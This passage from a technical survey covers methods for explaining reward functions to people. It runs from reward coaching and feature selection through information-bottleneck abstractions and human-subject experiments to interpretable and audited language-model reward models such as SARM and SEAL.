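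These results show that it matters which examples people see. But the participants already knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, while a person who reads that a robot loses 1 point per step has no similar knowledge of what that number should be.

### Telling people only what they lack

*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) describes RARE, a framework for a robot that works with a person and has the full reward function of their joint task. Unlike the approaches above, RARE chooses what to state based on what the person already knows. It assumes that a person who acts badly is planning sensibly but doesn't know part of the reward function.

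RARE splits the reward function into components and considers every combination that the person might know. For each combination, it computes how a sensible agent would behave and how likely that agent would be to make the person's moves. On a grid with +10 in one corner and +100 in another, someone who heads for the +10 has probably not noticed the +100. The robot then assumes the person knows the most likely combination and simulates what they will do next. It repeats the simulation with each missing component added in turn to find which addition would raise the true reward most. The robot explains that component if the expected benefit justifies an interruption.

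Tabrez and colleagues tried this with 26 people, who each played a colour version of Sudoku with a robot arm. The participant and the robot filled a six-by-six board from opposite sides. Two blocks of the same colour could not share a row or touch, even diagonally. When a participant picked up a block that would make the game impossible to finish, the robot interrupted before they could place it. One group heard only that the move would lead to failure. A second group also heard which rule the move would eventually break. Participants who made no such mistakes heard nothing and formed a third group.

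When the warning came without a reason, 8 of 10 games ended early because the participant ignored it, compared with 2 of 10 when it came with one. In the exit survey, participants who had heard no reason wrote that the move had looked valid and that they had not trusted the robot. Those who had heard a reason rated the robot as more helpful but not significantly more intelligent, and ratings of sociability did not differ significantly between the groups.

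The groups were small, but the difference in finished games is large. The robot may not have been supplying a missing piece of the reward, though, because the experimenters had taught everyone both rules beforehand and checked their understanding with short puzzles. One participant reported learning to think moves ahead. The participants probably knew the rules but failed to see that a legal move would force a violation later. If so, the explanations helped with planning, and a list of the rules would not have. The study also had no group that received a full statement of the reward at the moment of the mistake, so it can't show that a tailored subset works better.

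Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of RARE. It looks only for missing components, so it can't correct someone who believes in a reward that doesn't exist. The number of combinations also doubles with each component, so 3 components give 8 combinations and 20 give more than a million.

*One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) introduced a successor called SPEAR, which finds a suitable wording much faster than earlier methods. It searches a stock of phrases for the set with the lowest total weight that covers every place the listener should avoid, and it gives a high weight to phrases that also cover the route the listener should take. On some simulated maps it could choose from nearly 10,000 phrases within 50 seconds. The phrases don't have to be accurate. If only part of the central hallway is burning, the system may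 announce that the hallway is on fire, as long as this sends the listener out by a good route. That is reasonable in an evacuation, but it gives the listener a false idea of the reward, and they would avoid the safe part of the hallway on a later trip. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes tested SPEAR with simulated evacuees and robots, but not with human participants.

### When readers take omitted features to be irrelevant

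The main risk of stating only a subset of features is that the reader will assume the missing ones have a weight of 0. Someone who learns only that the delivery robot gets +10 per delivery and −3 per mud square will correctly expect it to go round the mud on map A, but will wrongly expect the same on map B, because they will think it would travel any distance to avoid a single mud square. A subset with only mud and steps fails on map C, where the reader would expect the robot to take the crowded corridor.

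Some evidence suggests a similar effect in people. Merker and colleagues had 12 participants guide a robot arm by hand after the robot had named the feature it was uncertain about. When it named the distance to people, the participants' demonstrations became much less consistent on the other features. The spread of their distances from the laptop was 3.36 times as large as when the robot had named nothing. The experimenters reminded participants before each round that all four features mattered, but also told them to concentrate on the one the robot had named. The study therefore shows a shift of attention, not necessarily a belief that the other features were unimportant. Merker and colleagues' learning algorithm accounts for this shift by giving little weight to what such demonstrations suggest about the unnamed features.

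The study also shows the danger of naming a feature without a sign or a weight. When the robot expressed uncertainty about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept as far away as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before.

An explainer can check in advance whether an omission would mislead the reader about a particular choice. For two routes, let K be the difference in reward from the features shown, and O the difference from the features omitted. If K is larger than O in absolute value, the omitted features can't reverse the choice. With deliveries and mud shown and steps omitted, K is 6 and O is −3 on map A, so the reader predicts the right route. On map B, K is 3 and O is −4, so the reader predicts the wrong one.

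If this check fails, the explainer can show another feature or merge features instead of dropping them. If there is no room for either, a short warning helps, such as "The robot also counts steps, and it will cross a mud square if the detour takes more than three extra steps."

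## Grouping features into weighted abstractions

Merging features shortens an explanation without dropping any of them. Suppose the delivery robot's designer now distinguishes four kinds of ground. On top of the usual −1 per step, a mud square gives −3, a gravel square −2, a grass square −0.5 and a tiled square 0. An explainer could replace these four numbers with two, saying that rough ground (mud or gravel) gives −2.5 per square and smooth ground (grass or tile) gives −0.25. Sanneman and Shah call this a reward abstraction. It loses some accuracy, because no square gives exactly −2.5, but it still covers every kind of ground, so the reader has no reason to think that gravel has no penalty.

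The explainer has to decide which features belong together and what weight each group should have. A person can name the groups and use regression to fit the weights, or an algorithm can find both.

### Concepts that people name

For their own experiment, Sanneman and Shah planned to define concepts in advance and learn their weights by regression, which finds the weights that best predict known values. Suppose someone sorts the ground into soft (mud and grass) and hard (gravel and tile). If all four kinds are equally common, regression gives each group the average of its members, which is −1.75 for soft ground and −1 for hard. Both concepts are easy to understand, but they explain this reward badly. A reader would expect the robot to prefer gravel to grass, but it prefers grass by 1.5 points per square.

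The averages also depend on how common each kind of ground is. If mud were three times as common as grass, the weight for soft ground would drop to about −2.4, even though the reward function stayed the same. A group's weight is therefore accurate only for places with a similar mix of ground.

Sanneman and Shah took the idea of user-defined concepts from two earlier works. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, dealt with data that have about a thousand features. A patient's record, for instance, contains counts of many separate codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, while a clinician thinks in terms of conditions such as anxiety. Their method builds each concept in four steps:

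1. The person gives the concept one starting feature, such as the code for generalised anxiety.
2. The algorithm proposes another feature. It shortlists the 5% of features that would most improve its predictions, then picks the one the person seems most likely to accept, based on how often it occurs in the same records as features the person has already accepted or rejected.
3. The person accepts or rejects the proposal.
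4. After each acceptance, the algorithm refits the concepts' weights by logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum.

A concept counts as present if at least one of its features is present. The person's veto keeps the concept's meaning close to its name. Adding a code for insomnia to "anxiety" might improve the predictions, but the weight for anxiety would then partly be a weight for insomnia, and a reader would have no way of knowing that.

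To test the method, Lage and Doshi-Velez used restaurant reviews to predict whether a restaurant had a good rating, and the records of patients with depression to predict whether a doctor would prescribe a certain type of drug. They also ran a logistic regression limited to about as many raw features as there were concepts, which amounts to showing a feature subset. Predictions from the concepts were more accurate, at 78.0% against 69.6% for the restaurants and 60.6% against 58.8% for the patients. A random forest, which is a strong method but hard for people to read, reached 93.5% and 67.0%. Merging features therefore worked better than selecting them, but the readable concepts were still a good deal less accurate than the random forest, especially on the restaurants.

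These experiments used simulated people, who accepted any feature on a list that Lage and Doshi-Velez had written beforehand. The method also predicts categories, whereas a reward is a number, so explaining a reward would require replacing logistic regression with linear regression. That is a small change, but the accuracy figures may not hold for rewards.

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that explains why an agent did not follow a different plan suggested by the user. People name the concepts they think matter, and the researchers train a classifier for each one to detect whether it holds in a given state. The system then searches for a small set of concepts that is enough to show why the user's plan costs more. In one version of the puzzle game *Sokoban*, where pushing a box from certain pink squares costs 10 instead of 1, seven students who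 had tried the game described 38 concepts.

The figure it attaches to a concept is a lower bound, unlike a regression weight. In an example based on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. For the delivery robot, rough ground would cost at least 2 per square, whereas regression gives an average of 2.5. Lower bounds, unlike averages, can guarantee that the user's plan is worse than the agent's. If the bounds for the steps of the user's plan add up to more than the agent's plan costs, the user's plan must be worse, whatever each step really costs.

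However, the system estimates these bounds from a sample of states, and a bound will be too high if the sample omits the lowest-cost case. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that each bound is correct. Their system also reports when no combination of the available concepts explains the difference in cost, so the user knows that a concept is missing. Regression would still produce weights for soft and hard ground in that case, and only someone who checked the errors would notice the problem.

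In a test of the cost explanations, 16 of 20 responses favoured them over a plain list of what each action cost, even though the list was shorter. In another test, players who had made an illegal move either learned which concept was missing or saw a map of the important areas of the screen. They finished the game in 44 seconds on average with concepts and 134 seconds with maps, but these explanations concerned which moves are possible, not the reward.

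All these methods fit concepts to an existing model or dataset. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) instead builds concepts such as helpfulness and correctness into a reward model during training.

### Complexity and distortion

Dividing the ground into soft and hard made a poor explanation because the groups were not based on the rewards. To compare groupings, an explainer needs to measure how much detail each one contains and how much error it causes. Sanneman and colleagues measure detail by complexity and error by reward distortion.

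Reward distortion is the mean squared error of the best prediction of the reward from the group. With rough and smooth ground, the prediction for mud and gravel is −2.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both cases. The prediction for grass and tile is −0.25, which is wrong by 0.25. If all four are equally common, the distortion is

(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) / 4 ≈ 0.156

Complexity is the number of bits of information the group preserves about the original features. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, such as whether the ground is rough. The table gives both measures for six groupings.

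| Groups | Predicted rewards | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | −1.375 | 0 bits | 1.42 |
| {mud, tile} and {gravel, grass} | −1.5 and −1.25 | 1 bit | 1.41 |
| {mud, grass} and {gravel, tile} | −1.75 and −1 | 1 bit | 1.28 |
| {mud, gravel} and {grass, tile} | −2.5 and −0.25 | 1 bit | 0.156 |
| {mud}, {gravel} and {grass, tile} | −3, −2 and −0.25 | 1.5 bits | 0.031 |
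| All four listed separately | −3, −2, −0.5 and 0 | 2 bits | 0 |

The three groupings with two equal groups have the same complexity, but their distortion differs by a factor of nine. Someone who learned the weights for {mud, tile} and {gravel, grass} would predict rewards hardly better than someone who knew only the overall average. Going from one bit to two removes much less error than choosing the first bit well.

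Low distortion doesn't guarantee correct predictions of behaviour. Suppose the robot can choose between two routes of four squares each. One has three gravel squares and a tile, for a total of −6 before the step penalties. The other has two mud squares and two grass squares, for a total of −7. The robot takes the gravel route. A reader who knows only the weights for rough and smooth ground would calculate −7.75 for the gravel route and −5.5 for the muddy one, and would predict that the robot takes the muddy one. The error on each square is small, but the errors add up enough to reverse the ranking of the routes.

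### The information bottleneck

There are only 15 ways to divide four kinds of ground into groups, but there are more than four billion billion ways to divide 25. To search for good groupings automatically, Sanneman and colleagues use the information bottleneck, a method that compresses an input while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. It looks for the groups Z that

maximise I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

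Here X is the original features, Y is the reward and Z is the group that the explanation mentions. The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity gives about another. I(Y; Z) is therefore how much the group tells the reader about the reward, and Sanneman and colleagues call it informativeness. I(X; Z) is the complexity. It compares the probability of each group before and after one learns the features:

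I(X; Z) = Σ P(x) Σ P(z | x) log₂ [P(z | x) / P(z)]

The outer sum is over the inputs and the inner sum is over the groups. Before anyone looks at the ground, the probability that it is rough is ½. Once they see mud, the probability is 1, so mud gives log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit. The other three kinds of ground also give 1 bit each, so the average is 1 bit, as in the table.

The number β sets the penalty on each bit of detail. When β is high, the best solution puts everything in one group. As β falls, the best solution uses more groups. Sanneman and colleagues used embo, a solver that Piasini, Filipowicz and colleagues wrote for data on two variables that each take a limited number of values (*Embo*, 2021). It needs the joint distribution of inputs and rewards, so Sanneman and colleagues computed the reward of every input. They describe the result as a range of groupings from coarse to fine, with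 features of similar reward in the same group.

This description needs a qualification when rewards are exact. Each of the robot's four kinds of ground has its own reward, so a group conveys as many bits about the reward as about the ground. Grouping the ground into rough and smooth scores 1 − β, and so does the bad grouping that puts mud with tile. The full list scores 2 − 2β, so it is best for any positive β below 1, while a single group is best for any β above 1. Mutual information treats −3, −2 and 0 only as different labels, so it doesn't matter that −2 is closer to −3 than 0 is.

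*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) proves that this happens whenever the input fully determines the quantity to be predicted, and that it nearly happens when the input almost determines it. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates the result and says that the intermediate solutions all tie at β = 1. A solver might return one of them at that value, but the objective does not rank the pair of rough and smooth ground above a worse pair.

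An explainer can avoid the problem by penalising distortion directly, as the related field of rate distortion theory does. The aim is then to minimise the distortion plus λ times the complexity, where λ is again the price of a bit. If every kind of ground must belong to exactly one group, the best groupings for the delivery robot are as follows:

| Price per bit, λ | Best grouping |
|---|---|
| Above 1.27 | All four together |
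| 0.25 to 1.27 | {mud, gravel} and {grass, tile} |
| 0.0625 to 0.25 | {mud}, {gravel} and {grass, tile} |
| Below 0.0625 | All four listed separately |

As the penalty for having more groups falls, the groups split in a sensible order. Rough ground separates from smooth first, then mud from gravel, and finally grass from tile, which differ least.

The qualification matters for anyone who wants to generate explanations this way, but it does little to weaken Sanneman and colleagues' experiments with people, because the groupings they showed ranged from one region to eight and they measured each one's distortion directly.

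### Experiments with grids and colours

The experiments tested whether distortion predicts how well people understand a reward and whether complexity predicts their mental workload. Research on language gave some reason to expect this. Languages tend to name colours so that their words convey nearly as much as possible for the complexity of the vocabulary. "Crimson" is more precise than "red", but a language that makes such distinctions needs more words.

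In the navigation task, each square of a 5×5 grid had a reward between −1 and +1, and participants had to find the best path from a start to a goal. One version, which Sanneman and colleagues call the Manhattan grid, had a continuous reward, with +1 at one square and 0.33 less for each horizontal or vertical step away from it, down to −1. The other version had random rewards, so neighbouring squares did not form natural groups.

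In the colour task, participants had to collect coloured samples along a path through a grid. The reward for each of the 122 colours depended on how much blue it contained. The continuous version used the blue value itself, from 0 to 1. The discontinuous version divided the blue values into eight bands and gave neighbouring bands very different rewards, so two almost identical colours could have rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. In both tasks, the explanation was a heat map showing the average reward of each group.

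The experimenters also built groupings for the wrong target, so that they could separate the effects of complexity and distortion. With only the best groupings, distortion would have fallen whenever complexity rose. In the grids, some groupings were meant to predict a square's horizontal or vertical position, which divided the grid into strips. In the colour task, some were meant to predict the amount of red. One of these split the colours into two groups with average blue values of 0.43 and 0.47, so knowing a colour's group barely helped to predict its blue value. With three targets and five levels of complexity, each reward function had 15 possible explanations.

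The experimenters excluded 6 of the 51 participants in the navigation experiment and 2 of the 47 in the colour experiment for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. Each participant saw one explanation of a continuous reward and one of a discontinuous reward. They ranked squares or colours by reward (feature ranking), drew the path they thought best (best demonstration), and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index.

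The table shows the Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. Where the table gives no p-value, p was below 0.001.

| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, continuous | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
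| Colours, discontinuous | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

Feature ranking got worse with distortion in all four cases. The correlation of −0.97 is so strong that it probably reflects the heat maps as much as the participants. Participants could see the map while they ranked the squares, so they could read most of the answer from it, and a map with the wrong regions led to a wrong ranking. Drawing a path required them to use the information, and those correlations were weaker.

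The evidence on workload is less clear. All four correlations were positive, but only the one for the random grid was significant. Sanneman and colleagues then pooled the two reward functions within each task and fitted a model that gave each participant their own baseline, since some people report higher workload whatever they are doing. In this analysis, workload rose significantly with complexity in both tasks:

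- Navigation: workload = 79.80 + 33.50 × complexity
- Colours: workload = 156.23 + 39.43 × complexity

Each extra bit added a similar amount of workload in both tasks, but the starting level was almost twice as high for colours. Sanneman and colleagues suggest using such results to set the length of an explanation. A designer would choose the highest acceptable workload, find the complexity it allows, and minimise distortion at that complexity. With a workload limit of 130, the navigation model would allow about 1.5 bits, enough to separate mud, gravel and smooth ground. In the colour model, even a single group would exceed the limit. The designer would have to measure workload again for each new task and display.

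The relationship between an explanation's level of detail and the work of interpreting it may also not be linear. Sanneman and colleagues note that an explanation can become so coarse that it is harder to interpret, and simplifying it further would then add work. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, a 2025 study of human learning, proposes that people compress rewards themselves, for example by remembering only the colour of a complicated goal picture. If so, readers may simplify a detailed explanation without help, or may struggle with a ready-made grouping that differs from their own.

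### Why the paths failed in the colour task

Distortion did not reliably predict the quality of the paths people drew in the colour task. In the pooled analysis, the effect was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.12), whereas in the grids it was significant (p < 0.001).

Sanneman and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that some participants guessed the best path by chance, even with a useless heat map. The other is how the heat map was displayed. In the navigation task, it covered the same grid that participants had to cross. In the colour task, they had to find each sample's colour on a separate chart, read its reward from the heat map, and then plan a path through another grid.

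The fitted models give some support to the second explanation. At zero distortion, the model for the grids predicts a best-demonstration score of 1.02, essentially the maximum of 1, while the model for colours predicts only 0.73. Lucky guesses can explain why people did well on colours with bad explanations, but not why they did worse with good explanations than in the grids. Both causes may have contributed, and similar colours may also have been difficult to tell apart.

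Sanneman and colleagues also found some evidence that abstraction works better with continuous rewards, because feature ranking followed distortion more closely for the continuous reward in each task. The differences are modest, and the order was reversed for best demonstration in the grids. The idea is still plausible, because if neighbouring squares have similar rewards, a group can be a single patch of the map that a person can see at a glance. On the random grid, squares with similar rewards may be scattered.

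### Limits of automatic groupings

Exact solvers work with a complete table of inputs and rewards, which is easy to build for 25 squares or 122 colours but impossible for the images from a robot's camera. Approximate methods replace the table with a neural network. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) introduces one that maps each input to a small set of learned vectors, which act as the groups, and limits complexity by penalising an upper bound on it. *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (2023) extends this approach to produce groupings at a range of complexity levels and involves a person in the process. Sanneman and colleagues expect that such methods could be combined with their explanations, but their experiments used only the exact solver.

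The groups an algorithm finds also have no names. "Rough ground" happens to describe mud and gravel well, but if gravel and grass had similar rewards, the explainer would need to invent a term or list the group's members. The concepts in Lage and Doshi-Velez's method have clear names but may not divide the reward well. An explainer could combine the two approaches by asking people for several sets of concepts and choosing the set with the lowest distortion.

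Grouping features well also requires access to the true reward, which is needed to calculate distortion and to choose groups that reduce it. The strips and red-based groupings show how badly an explanation can fail when it follows the wrong target. An auditor who can run a learned reward function can obtain its values, even if the function is a neural network, but an observer who has only seen the agent's behaviour cannot. Sanneman and colleagues leave for future work how to build good groupings without the reward function.

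Distortion is also an average, so it can hide rare collisions, as averaging feature importance across maps did. Suppose a collision, which has a penalty of 50 points, happens on one square in 100,000. Merging collisions with tile would add only about 0.025 to the distortion, less than the 0.031 from merging grass with tile, so an explainer limited to four groups would hide the collisions. Penalizing each bit instead of limiting the number of groups avoids this, because a separate group for collisions adds only about 0.0002 bits, though the reader still has another line to read.

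The most general objection is that a simplified explanation may be unfaithful to what it explains. Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers reject approximate explanations of finished systems for this reason. They consider the debate important, but reply that their work still has practical value because many opaque systems are in use with no explanation at all.

This is a good reason to prefer a rough explanation to none when the reader only needs a general idea of the reward. It is less convincing when someone will act on the explanation, because a person who has read that rough ground gives −2.5 may confidently predict the wrong route, whereas a person with no explanation knows that they are ignorant. The explainer can reduce this risk by stating the error along with the weight, as in "Rough ground gives −2.5 per square, give or take 0.5." This adds only a few words, and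 the reader can see not to rely on the figure when two routes are close in reward.

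## Finding features inside a neural reward model

A neural reward model has no list of features. It takes raw data, such as the pixels of a game screen or the words of a chatbot's answer, and turns it into a score through many layers of arithmetic. None of the intermediate numbers has a name like "mud squares". Before anyone can state each feature's weight, they have to recover features from the trained network or build a network that computes readable ones.

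### Early work on games and control tasks

The first attempts borrowed tools from research on image classifiers. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* trained networks to predict known rewards from images and then tried to find out how they did it. It used saliency maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would change the predicted reward, and occlusion maps, which show the effect of blurring each region. The researchers formed hypotheses from these maps and tested them with hand-made images.

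In one grid task, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The network received an image from before each move and one from after it. A correct reward function would use the first image to locate the block and the second to determine whether the agent covers it. But according to the saliency maps, the output depended mainly on the second image. The researchers guessed that the network gave 0 if a goal block was visible there and 1 if not, which works because the agent hides the block by standing on it. The hand-made images supported this guess. The network's output was close to 1 when there was no goal block and close to 0 when there were two blocks and the agent stood on one of them.

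In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the network's reward depended most on the score display, which changes at the moment a point is scored. In *Breakout*, the display changes one step later, and the reward depended on the ball instead.

These findings did not predict what an agent would do. When the researchers put goal blocks in both corners, the faulty network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else, when the true rewards were 1 and 0. Agents trained on either reward still did almost equally well, because reaching a goal earned the most in both cases. A saliency map gives equal weight to every change in the output, even if the change doesn't affect how the options rank, which is all that an agent's best behaviour depends on.

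*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* addresses part of this problem with potential-based shaping, which changes a reward without changing the best behaviour. An algorithm searches for the potential that makes the reward simplest, and the simplified reward is then plotted. Simplicity can be measured by the average size of the rewards or by how much they change from one step to the next. For example, the shaped delivery reward gave +1 for a dry step towards the customer and −3 for a dry step away, an average size of 2. Removing the shaping makes both rewards −1, which halves the average size.

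On 10×10 grids, the method recovered something close to the original reward from several shaped versions, including a randomly shaped one. But rewards learned from preference comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, and rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. Since shaping could not remove this noise, it probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. The plots do not show which features cause these errors.

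Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, built the features in from the start. Their reward function is a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a speed is above some threshold. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. The algorithm grows the tree as follows:

1. A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better.
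2. The algorithm estimates a total value for each trajectory from these comparisons.
3. It divides each total equally among the trajectory's time steps. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the steps that end up there.
4. It splits the leaf whose division most reduces the squared error, and repeats this up to a maximum number of leaves.

The result is still a linear reward function. Its features are the numbers of time steps spent in each leaf, and its weights are the leaf rewards. Bewley and Lecue tried the method on four benchmark tasks, with simulated and human preferences. They report that it learned suitable rewards from little feedback, but they also report some failures. Each split in the tree tests a single input variable, so the method needs variables that are meaningful on their own, unlike individual pixels.

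*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) replaced these tests with small learned functions of the whole input. In *CartPole*, a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its stretch of track. The simulated preferences depended on both the pole's angle and the cart's position, but the learned tree used mainly the angle and had no clear boundary for the position. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. An agent trained on this reward scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position but averaged 7.7 when it started at the edge of the track, where an agent trained on the true reward averaged 172. An ordinary neural reward model had the same fault, but the fault was visible before training an agent only in the tree.

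Trees became less useful as the tasks grew. With images of the digits 0 to 3, agents reached 95.3% of the best possible return when the reward came from a single leaf, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. With all ten digits, the figures were 92.9% and 97.7%, and the deeper tree was hard to read. On two Atari games, none of the trees matched the ordinary network on the measure less affected by outliers. The best tree versions averaged the rewards of all the leaves, so no single path explained the score. Kalra and Brown could still see that the *Breakout* tree rewarded screens with bricks missing, but they found no sign that it recognised the ball hitting a brick.

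### The last layer of a language reward model

A language reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Engineers usually start with a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a single list of weights. They then train it on pairs of responses that people or other models have compared. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

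P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores 2 points more than response B, the probability that A is preferred is 88%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

The last step of the calculation is

r = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, the numbers that the network has computed by the end of the response, and b is a constant. This is the same linear form as the delivery robot's reward function, with h in place of the features. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an openly available reward model, h contains 4,096 numbers. Anyone who downloads the model can print all 4,096 weights, but the activations they multiply have no names.

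Naming the activations one by one might not help, because an explainer could combine them into different features without changing any rewards, just as the delivery robot's designer could replace the mud and step features with muddy and dry squares. The formula doesn't favor any one set of features, so the explainer needs another way to choose.

### Building readable features into the model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, choose features that are rarely active. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list, in which almost every entry is 0, and then reconstructs the original list from it. Researchers hope that each entry will respond to one recognisable thing. Zhang and colleagues build their reward model, SARM, in four steps:

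1. They train an autoencoder on activations from a middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, taken at the ends of sentences in 50 million pieces of web text. For the model with 8 billion parameters, there are about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
2. They discard the later layers of the language model and give each feature a weight. The reward is the sum of the active features multiplied by their weights.
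3. They train the weights and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs, while keeping the part of the autoencoder that computes the features fixed.
4. They collect passages that activate each feature, and the language model GPT-4o describes what the passages have in common.

This produces entries such as "Calculations and programming", with a weight of +0.000801, and "Harmful actions and advice", with a weight of −0.000877. The score of any response is a sum of at most 192 contributions, far fewer than 65,000. This is still too many to read at a glance, so an explainer would have to select or group them.

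The table compares SARM with other models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores better answers above worse ones. The "Ties" column covers questions with several acceptable answers.

| Model | Overall | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, from the 8-billion-parameter model | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| The same with a randomly initialised encoder | 68.4 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
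| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 87.3 | 85.4 |

Readable features did not lower overall accuracy here, but most of SARM's lead over the Skywork model comes from ties, and SARM does worse on safety. The drop with a random encoder suggests that the pretrained features help. Comparing SARM to the same shortened language model with an ordinary last layer would show more directly how much readability lowers accuracy. The smaller versions of SARM, built from a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 62.5 and 64.2.

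A person can also choose the features before training. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) compute every reward from scores for ten named concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One part of the network estimates how strongly a response shows each concept and how uncertain that estimate is. Another part uses the prompt to set a weight for each concept, and the reward is the weighted sum of the ten scores.

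The weights depend on the prompt, so each prompt has its own list of weights. Safety might have a large weight for a question about medication and a small one for a request for a poem. A reader can learn why one response scored higher than another, but has to look at many prompts to learn what the model rewards in general.

The concepts also need training labels, which GPT-4o provides by judging which of two responses is better on a given concept. Labelling every concept for every pair would be expensive, so Laguna and colleagues choose the labels with the highest expected information gain. Suppose two equally plausible versions of the model give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 that the first response is more coherent. The average is 0.5, and a label would help to show which version is right, so the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. If both versions gave 0.5, the average would be the same, but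 a label would not help to choose between them, so the gain would be 0.

On UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts and model responses, this rule improved the accuracy of the concepts faster than random selection. Accuracy at predicting the preferred response was similar under every selection rule. All these models had the ten-concept bottleneck, so the comparison does not show how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

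Laguna and colleagues also criticise ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt. They object that some of its concepts are redundant and that its developers did not evaluate each concept separately. Separate evaluation matters because a model can predict preferences well even if its "honesty" score is a poor measure of honesty.

### Recovering features from a finished model

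SARM and the concept bottleneck are new reward models. An auditor often has to explain a reward model that is already in use, and replacing it with a more readable one would not show what the original model rewards.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, need only the model's scores. They used 160,800 pairs of conversations from a dataset that Anthropic published for training helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation with 19 yes-or-no features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two targets, and the other 17 were features that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then found the weights that best predicted the reward:

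reward = baseline for the prompt + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error

This is the method that Sanneman and Shah planned for their user-defined concepts, applied to text. The separate baseline for each prompt matters because the two conversations in a pair are mostly identical.

Revel and colleagues compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one from before and one from after training on this dataset. Before training, a harmless conversation scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one whose other labels were the same. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher than the harmful one, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore changed the model's priorities in roughly the intended direction, though the model still rewarded style.

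In 26% of pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the conversation that people had rejected, down from 43% before training. Some of the human labels may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. In 73% of all pairs, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness gave no reason to prefer either conversation.

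The weights also depend on the dataset, just as the weight for soft ground depended on how common mud was. If harmless answers tend to share some property that is not among the 19 features, the weight for harmlessness will include that property's effect.

An auditor who has the whole network can look inside it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that traces the score back through the layers. Each layer of a language model has two components: an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and an MLP, a small network that processes the result. Both add their output to a running list of activations. The final list h is therefore the starting list plus all these additions. Multiplying each addition by the reward weights splits the score into a starting contribution, one contribution from each component, and the constant b:

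r = w · h₀ + w · a₁ + w · a₂ + … + w · a₆₄ + b

The two models that Nadaf tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, each have 32 layers and therefore 64 components. ArmoRM has no single list of reward weights, so the library uses the average over the model's 19 objectives.

The experiments used about 695 preference pairs per model. In the Skywork model, the difference between the two responses reached, on average, half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, this point came earlier, at 64% to 78% depending on the kind of pair, and varied much more. In every category tested, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs.

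This shows which parts of the network contribute to the score, such as the MLP in layer 32, but not which properties of the response those parts respond to. The library can also split the score among the features of a sparse autoencoder, which would give an existing reward model a feature list like SARM's. Nadaf had not yet run that experiment.

### How far to trust the names

Language models supplied many of the labels in this research. GPT-4o described SARM's features and judged the concepts for the bottleneck, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the conversations for SEAL. Using language models makes it possible to label thousands of features or conversations, but the labels are only as accurate as the models' judgements. Revel and colleagues found that some of their labels may change when a different language model assigns them.

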